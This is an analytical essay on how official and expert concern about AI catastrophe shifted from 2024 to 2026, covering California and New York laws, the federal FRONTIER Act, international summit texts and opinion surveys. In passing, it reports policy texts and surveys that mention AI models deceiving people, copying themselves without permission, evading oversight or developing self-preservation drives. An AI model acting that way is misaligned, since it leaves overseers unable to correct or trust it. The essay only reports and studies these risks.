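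Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

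New York, like California, kept disclosure duties but dropped the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027.

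Disputes over enforcement began quickly. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, which the company denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

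### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws by passing its own, which lawyers call pre-emption. The first major attempt to do this for AI failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The vote was a victory for state regulation in general, but it is weak evidence of how seriously senators took extinction, because most state AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophe and many senators wanted to protect rules about children, consumers or artists.

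President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft federal law that combined rules for frontier AI with a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop models. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors narrowed the ban and introduced the frontier rules in July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office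 lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill as the laws the act aimed to displace.

In substance, the FRONTIER Act is closer to the bill Newsom vetoed than to the one he signed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
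| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Required outside audit | Yes | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | None | Commerce secretary can suspend development or use for 90 days, renewably |

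Scott Peters, one of the eight Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Like the working group's report, his sponsorship suggests that he objected to SB 1047's design, or to a state acting alone, rather than to the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. But he may have changed his mind in the two years between.

By late November 2026 Congress had passed neither this bill nor a rival Senate draft, so SB 53 remained in force. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had announced a further change on 19 November that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. She had not yet released the full text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

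### Reversal or delay

The veto now seems to have delayed the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, which would have begun in 2025 under SB 1047 and began in January 2026 under SB 53. It did more lasting damage to efforts to pass a rule on stopping dangerous models. Two years later, neither California nor New York had such a rule for frontier models, and the federal version was only a proposal.

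The state laws count somewhat against the idea that concern had collapsed. In a reversed cascade, legislators and governors would have followed one another away from the subject. Instead, Wiener returned with another bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. Its approach differed from SB 1047's, so his signature is what we would expect if he had objected only to the earlier bill's method. But SB 53 was also much easier to sign, because it required less of companies and Anthropic had endorsed it outright. A governor with little interest in catastrophe could have signed it to show he was acting on AI, so the signing's likelihood ratio is probably also close to 1.

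Models had also improved in the year between the two bills, and the working group cited newer evidence of danger. Legislation may therefore have returned more because of that evidence than because the alarm of 2023 persisted. That would be consistent with concern based on shared evidence, in which case the law could change again if the evidence changed.

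## 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit and the turn in official language

California's legislators kept working on catastrophic risk through 2025, but the subject had almost disappeared from international meetings. Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and issued a joint text at each. Most of the countries that signed at Bletchley also signed the later texts, so changes in the wording are a rough measure of how much attention governments gave catastrophic risk.

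### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do something other than what people want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

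The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two texts. In the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes the risks more specifically than the Bletchley declaration. These include models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

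The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. It calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and commends the two earlier summits. But the only risk it promises to address is the one AI poses to "information integrity". The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is about spreading AI's benefits, and its one short section on security favours voluntary measures led by industry.

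| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed, besides the EU | 28 | 27 | 58 | 87 |
| How many of the 28 Bletchley countries signed | 28 | 25 | 22 | 26 |
| US, UK and China | All three | US and UK | China | All three |
| Severe risks named | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | None | None |
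| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

The later texts are somewhat shorter, but not nearly enough to explain the drop in the last row. CEPA, a European policy think tank, points out in its commentary *AI summitry growth beats safety* that the New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the word "safety" either.

The counts also indicate that official language about severe risks changed between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025. Ministers in Seoul wrote more about these risks than governments had at Bletchley. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which interprets the language of AI executives and officials without counting words, identifies an early sign of the change in Seoul, where the hosts added innovation to the agenda.

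A joint text is weak evidence of what each signatory thinks, because the host usually decides what it says. France's draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January, which Transformer published in *Leaked*, is nearly identical to the final version, so the sixty signatures are closer to one judgement than to sixty independent ones. Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, so some of the difference between the first two texts and the last two may only reflect how British priorities differ from those of France and India.

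### What governments and companies did about their promises

The ministers in Seoul had promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risk becomes severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. Without such thresholds, a government has no agreed point at which to demand safeguards. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan for setting any.

Companies did better, though not well. Sixteen of them promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the French summit. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. A week after Paris, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that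 most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

More frameworks followed. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had made the commitment had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing, including Mistral, France's best-known AI company, and Zhipu of China. IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what they had promised.

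At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but by April 2024 three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By the end of that year, though, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. So practical work on severe risks was still growing a few months before officials dropped those risks from summit texts.

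### What happened in Paris

France changed "safety" to "action" in the event's name. Bletchley had been limited to about 100 people, but Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and announced €109 billion of it. He also said Europe would simplify its AI rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world" (DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, 2025).

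Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Transformer objected that researchers were finding more and more cases of AI models deceiving people. Even if Bouverot was right, the evidence was no stronger in November 2023, when France signed the Bletchley declaration, so she had cited no new reason to be less worried.

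The organisers gave little room to work that the earlier summits had started. The first full version of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, written with help from about 100 experts, had come out a week earlier. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers moved discussion of the report to a back room, and that groups who wanted to present company safety frameworks had to arrange their own sessions in hotels. He adds that there was little discussion of present harms either, which suggests that governments had lost interest in AI risks more broadly, not just in extinction.

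JD Vance, the American vice president, was blunter than the hosts. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He had come to talk about AI opportunity. Hodges (2025) records in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that he later said this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", a qualification most coverage left out. Vance objected mainly to regulation, especially Europe's, and people can share that objection whatever they think of the danger.

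### Two refusals to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Britain's stated complaint was that it included too little about serious dangers. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral institutions, diversity and the environment.

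The American objection doesn't explain why the statement left out severe risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the United Nations several times, so if the United States did set those conditions, France did not accept them. France had its own reasons for leaving out existential risk, and the Bletchley declaration had not mentioned it either.

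Britain may have had reasons beyond the one it gave. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. A year later Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which says even less about severe risks. Britain seems to have been guided more by a wish to stay close to Washington than by a firm standard for what such texts should contain. But around the time of the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He may have meant it and still seen no point in holding up a non-binding statement.

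### The turn beyond Paris

Days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and also gave it the job of protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

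*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the same change in other institutions. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers that included testing whether models could copy themselves. Its June 2025 summit statement on AI doesn't contain the word "safety". The main problems raised there are the strain on power grids and the danger that some people will miss out on the technology. The American AI Action Plan, published in July, addresses some risks but says that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also recommends that the Commerce Department remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks.

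Kraus gives counterexamples, such as new state laws, joint testing by several of the safety institutes and a consensus on research priorities that scientists reached in Singapore, but he considers them increasingly the exception. Most of them come from technical staff or lower levels of government and attract less attention than a speech by a head of state, so a reader who followed only summits would have overestimated how much had changed.

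At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, rejected global governance of AI and criticised policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the summits' move away from safety but doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic", and he complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" at the United Nations. Kratsios, a leading supporter of the turn, therefore thought that many officials elsewhere were still worried.

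The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, apparently because it imposed no obligations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration often describes its measures as voluntary or non-binding. The same article reports that Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi and that the renamed American institute still convened an international network of its counterparts. A British minister's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had said that the summit would showcase the report, which was better treatment than the first report received in Paris.

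### Three readings of Paris, and what came of them

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted by the summit. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) called it an opportunity to marginalise existential risk "once and for all". He thought officials had never really believed in the risk. In his account, they were embarrassed by the warnings of 2023 but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety", which let them work on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation while keeping the people who feared extinction happy.

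If he is right about the officials, they had little belief in AI catastrophe to begin with, so their silence in 2025 did not reflect a loss of belief. The Bletchley declaration is compatible with this, since "catastrophic" can describe a cyberattack. The Seoul statement is harder to reconcile with it, because ministers who only wanted to discuss ordinary security had no need to write about models that copy themselves without permission. Still, they may have signed such passages without much thought.

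MacCarthy hoped that testing institutes would survive under other names, and they did. He also hoped that discussion of AI catastrophe would end permanently, but the working group that advised Newsom wrote about loss of human control four months after the Paris summit, and the FRONTIER Act followed in 2026.

In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet feared the shift that MacCarthy welcomed. They compared it to the "AI winters" of earlier decades, when money and interest drained out of AI research. They saw some hope in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models and in Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration, and suggested that Britain and the EU could together champion safe AI. They also proposed splitting future summits into one track on the most advanced models and another on AI's benefits.

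Their forecast was about right for the summits. India did not restore Bletchley's agenda, and Britain signed the New Delhi text instead of leading a group that wanted something stronger. Outside the summits, "winter" poorly describes the year that followed, when companies published more safety frameworks and California passed SB 53. In past AI winters, researchers lost their funding and left, but in 2025 government testing continued in both countries that had renamed their institutes.

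The forecaster Peter Wildeford also disliked the statement, and was glad that the United States and Britain had not signed it. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he pointed out that the consensus about AI had been very different in each year from 2022 to 2025, and predicted that it would be quite different again in 2026. His prediction looked wrong in February 2026, because the New Delhi summit had gone further in the same direction as Paris, but it looked right by the autumn, when governments had returned to the subject of AI catastrophe.

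Wildeford's prediction deserves some credit, since many people at the time thought official concern about safety was gone for good. But it was fairly easy to satisfy, because he did not say which way the consensus would move, and three changes in three years already made a fourth likely. He based it on how quickly opinion about AI had changed before, without relying on any view of what caused the changes, so its success does not favour any one explanation of what happened in Paris.

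### The issue-attention cycle

Governments' loss of interest may have been part of an issue-attention cycle, which the American economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 with public interest in the environment as his main example. The cycle has five stages:

1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events make the public suddenly aware of it. People are alarmed, and also confident that society can solve the problem if it tries.
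3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem is partly a by-product of things that benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others are bored. Meanwhile another issue reaches the second stage and draws attention away.
5. The problem enters a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals. Organisations founded during the second stage usually survive, so the problem still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

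Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem does not hurt most people directly, when a solution would threaten arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the problem is no longer exciting. AI catastrophe meets the first condition, since it has not hurt anyone yet, and the second, because the companies and countries that would have to slow down expect to profit from AI.

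The years from 2023 to 2025 fit the stages fairly well. ChatGPT and the open letters were the dramatic events, and the Bletchley summit had the second stage's mixture of alarm and confidence. The third stage began almost at once. In late 2023, about the time France signed the Bletchley declaration, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models. Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed bringing such models under the EU's AI Act. Between those two positions, investors had put €105 million into Mistral. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying cost too much.

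The fourth stage fits less well. Officials in 2025 were still interested in AI, and more leaders attended the Paris summit than either of its predecessors, but their focus had moved from AI's dangers to its economic benefits. Cost and competition from another issue were both factors in Paris, as the fourth stage predicts, except that the competing issue was the benefits of the same technology. The fifth stage fits again, since the institutes and the International AI Safety Report both survived the loss of interest in AI's dangers.

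Downs's stages are loose enough to fit almost any rise and fall after the fact, so their fit here does not prove that officials' beliefs stayed the same.

### New governments and competition with China

Elections also changed who spoke for Britain and the United States. Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as British prime minister in July 2024, and Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025. Trump soon rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety. Kraus argues that many Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because the term has sometimes covered bias and misinformation. If so, they could reject the phrase without having considered the evidence about catastrophe. Other governments then had a reason to avoid the topic, since they were already arguing with Washington about tariffs and military aid.

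Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich names DeepSeek as one of three causes of the turn, along with France's ambitions and the movement for open-source AI. R1 gave little reason to worry less about danger, since it suggested that more organisations could soon build very capable systems. But it also showed governments that they would lose more ground to competitors by pausing than they had thought.

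A government can therefore stop talking about a danger it still believes in. Suppose it thinks unrestrained AI development carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that its own restraint would cut this only to 4.5%, because its rivals would carry on. It may decide that half a percentage point is not worth falling behind. If all its rivals agreed to hold back too, the risk might fall by several percentage points, and the same government might support a treaty without having changed its 5% estimate.

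### What would tell the explanations apart

By the definition used here, policy salience unwound in 2025, at least at summits, because official attention fell steeply even though no new evidence had shown AI to be much safer. It is less clear that a reversed information cascade was the cause. Like the SB 1047 veto, the Paris statement does little by itself to distinguish between the possible explanations.

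The timing suggests that changes of government were not the whole explanation for the shift in official language. In the United States, the language did change when a new president took office. But France had turned against binding rules by late 2023, under a president in office since 2017, and had begun planning its "action" summit before Trump won. DeepSeek also came too late to explain the French position, but rivalry with American companies began early enough that it could have contributed.

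A reversed cascade should start when something weakens the original case for concern, or when the people who first made that case change their minds. Neither happened before Paris. Bengio spoke at many events during the summit week, and Russell told reporters that "you cannot have innovation without safety". The heads of the leading companies were predicting human-level AI within a few years, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. If governments had become concerned because of these people, they now had more reason to be concerned than in 2023.

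Macron spoke of resynchronising with the rest of the world because he was worried that Europe would lose business to countries with lighter rules. That is a reason to copy those countries even if one is certain they are wrong about the danger. So although his remark sounds like following a crowd, it doesn't fit the cascade model, in which people follow others because they think the others know something.

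Nobody has published an anonymous survey that asks ministers or their advisers for the probability of AI catastrophe before and after 2025. Knowing their private estimates would settle much of the question of why official language changed. If the estimates stayed the same while the speeches changed, the likely cause would be cost, competition or politics. A cascade would be much more plausible if the estimates fell too and officials could give no reason except that others had stopped worrying. Surveys from the same months cover the researchers who gave the warnings, but not the officials who received them.

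The explanations also differ on what should bring official attention back. Downs's cycle allows for revivals after dramatic events, and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted in 2025 that a major security incident involving a powerful model could draw attention back to AI risks. If the change of government in Washington were the main cause of the decline, attention should have stayed low until another election, but it returned in 2026 with Trump still in office.

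## Expert and public opinion from 2024 to mid-2026

Officials mostly stopped talking about AI catastrophe in early 2025. If experts and the public had been following them, or if all three had been following the same few scientists, surveys from the next year and a half should also show concern falling, but none does. Most of these surveys ran only once, though, with different questions and kinds of respondents, so they are better evidence of how high concern was than of whether it changed.

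### What worried researchers in the summer of 2024

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers that a University College London team ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. The team emailed about 99,500 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. About 5,300 finished the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 of the responses, 77% of them from people at universities or other research organisations.

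Respondents also answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies into about 50 topics, assigning each reply to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", and they cite the 3% figure to counter talk of extinction. But the figure somewhat understates concern about AI catastrophe, because 4.0% named alignment and control and 1.0% named human disempowerment. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 4% and 8.4% named at least one of the three concerns. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, also notes that more people worried about control than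 about extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, adds that few of the people who named misuse said what they meant, so some may have been thinking of engineered pandemics and others of students cheating.

About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were slightly more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

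### Why few name extinction when the median estimate is 5%

In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In London's survey, 3% of respondents named existential risk. Both results could easily have come from the same people, even though they seem inconsistent.

A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction from AI can sensibly name misinformation as her biggest worry if she believes AI is already spreading it. In principle, every researcher could put extinction at 5% without any of them naming it as their biggest worry. Similarly, most homeowners insure against fire, but few would say it worries them most.

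Asking people for a probability also leads them to give one. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%, but they are unlikely to name the subject as their main worry. About 10% of respondents had a particular interest in it, which is not far above the 4% to 8.4% who mentioned extinction or loss of control unprompted in the London survey.

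AI Impacts also acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, which suggests the share may be low.

London's open question therefore measured how much researchers think about catastrophe, while AI Impacts' question measured how likely they consider it when asked. The two figures are compatible, and together they suggest that many researchers give estimates that would justify concern but are not actively concerned. These estimates might change easily because researchers have given them little thought, but a change would have little effect on stated concern, since people seldom campaign against a danger they rarely think about.

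In another of the London results, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks, and only 9% said that the risks were larger. This is harder to reconcile with a 5% estimate. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction would have to expect enormous benefits, or care little about the distant future, to agree with the majority. Alternatively, many researchers may not take their own 5% estimate literally.

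O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, treats them as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that 15% of the people it contacted answered its survey, compared with about 4% for the London survey, and that it did more to check whether its respondents were typical. Both criticisms have merit, but only AI Impacts has asked the same question several times, which is necessary to detect a change.

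AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. The results would show whether researchers' estimates fell in the year after Bletchley, but they were still unpublished in March 2026. That month, the creator of a Manifold prediction market about them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That question is about policy, though, and a researcher's answer can change without any change in her estimate of the risk.

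### How much researchers know about the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, surveyed experts to find out why they disagree so much. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and got 111 responses. He does not say when he ran the survey.

Respondents fell roughly into two camps. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an independent agent and develop a drive for self-preservation. The camps were closer on some questions. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the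 danger is real but some of their colleagues exaggerate it.

Many respondents knew little about the arguments for concern. One of the main arguments is instrumental convergence, the general form of Hinton's point that more control helps with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even the alignment problem, the more general question of how to make AI systems do what people want, was unknown or known only by name to 33%.

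People who knew less were also less worried, so Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so differences in knowledge account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to learn about safety, because worried people have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that Field belonged to. They knew much more about safety and were much more worried than the other respondents, so they may have produced a good part of the correlation.

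Ignorance of specialist terms is also normal in a large field. In the same survey, 41% of respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, but this doesn't mean they rejected the theory.

Field tested the effect of information directly by giving each person one of four short texts to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. If the less worried researchers hadn't heard the arguments, one might expect a clear summary by Stuart Russell to have raised their concern more, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

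### How the choice of respondents shapes the answer

Several groups who think about AI risk more than the average researcher gave estimates in 2026. In February, 59 people at an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

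Between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. LEAP is a standing group of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

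In March 2026, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100. About 3 percentage points of that came from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

| Who answered | How they came to take part | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Invited as authors of papers, without being told that the survey covered extinction | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
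| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Chose to forecast | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Recruited to a standing panel | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Invited to a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
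| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Came to hear an author who expects extinction | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, if companies develop it largely unimpeded | 50% before the talk |

Some of these differences come from the questions. The safety leaders estimated the risk from all causes, and Kestin and Soares list their own wording as one of several reasons the Harvard figures were so much higher than AI Impacts'. Definitions also mattered within groups. One safety leader put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not be bad.

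Selection can produce differences just as large. Suppose again that the 10% of researchers with a particular interest average 50% and the rest average 12%, so that a random sample averages about 16%. If interested researchers are ten times as likely to be sampled, they make up just over half of the sample, and the average rises to 32%, close to the summit's mean, without anyone changing their mind.

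The safety leaders may still know more than other researchers, since they have spent years on the subject. But people often enter the field because they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to join. One critic of the survey similarly objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing certain views, given them memos by influential members of the same circle, and then asked for their opinions. The organisers replied that participants' votes had largely decided which memos were prominent, and that many participants had probably answered before reading them. If the critic is right, the 59 responses amount to far fewer independent opinions.

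Selection can also hide a fall in concern. If people who stop worrying leave AI safety for other work, surveys of those who remain could show a median risk estimate of 25% every year while the field shrinks. A stable median is therefore poor evidence that concern is robust. Surveys that follow the same people, including those who leave, would be much more informative.

### What people in government thought

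Officials' speeches in 2025 revealed little about their private estimates, but a later survey provides some evidence, at least for the United States. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national-security specialists, 87% of whom were current or former US government employees. Responses were confidential. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33% (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

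Most of these respondents didn't expect losing control to end in catastrophe, even though their answers sound more alarming than the figures from AI safety leaders. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI causing extinction within 50 years below 1%. The question didn't specify that the loss of control had to be permanent or severe, so they may have been thinking of incidents in which an AI system escapes temporarily and does limited damage.

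Like the researchers in London's survey, these specialists worried most about people misusing AI. When they ranked AI threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39% included humans gradually handing over decisions to AI.

Even so, many of them thought the risk was higher than society should accept. Of the 56 people who estimated both the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and the maximum acceptable chance, 45% put their estimate in a higher range than their maximum, and another 16% put the two in the same range. Only half of the sample gave both figures, and those who felt able to set a limit may have been more worried than the rest.

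The institute found its respondents through professional contacts and their recommendations, so people who already considered AI important were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, paid for the project. Nobody had asked the same group before 2025, so the answers can't show whether their concern fell around the time of the Paris summit. But they show that some people with government experience were worried about losing control of AI while American leaders rarely mentioned it. One would expect this if leaders had changed their language because of cost or competition rather than because officials had stopped believing in the danger.

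Foreign-policy experts were mainly pessimistic about how governments would handle AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 of them what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If the respondents are right, policymakers' attention to AI risk depends more on dramatic events than on how large experts privately think the risk is.

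### GPT-5 and the claim that the fears were wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about what would follow GPT-4. Many users were disappointed. The improvement seemed smaller than GPT-4's, and a fault on launch day sent many questions to a weaker version of the model. OpenAI had also withdrawn an older model that some people loved, and soon had to bring it back.

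Two days later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said doomers had predicted that one company's model would start improving itself and leave everyone else far behind, but that the leading companies' models were clustering at about the same level. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and said events had effectively proved it wrong.

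This was close to the kind of shock that can break a cascade. It was public, it pointed to less danger, and prominent people told everyone how to interpret it. If the concern had been fragile, researchers with private doubts should have begun to voice them, which should have encouraged others to do the same.

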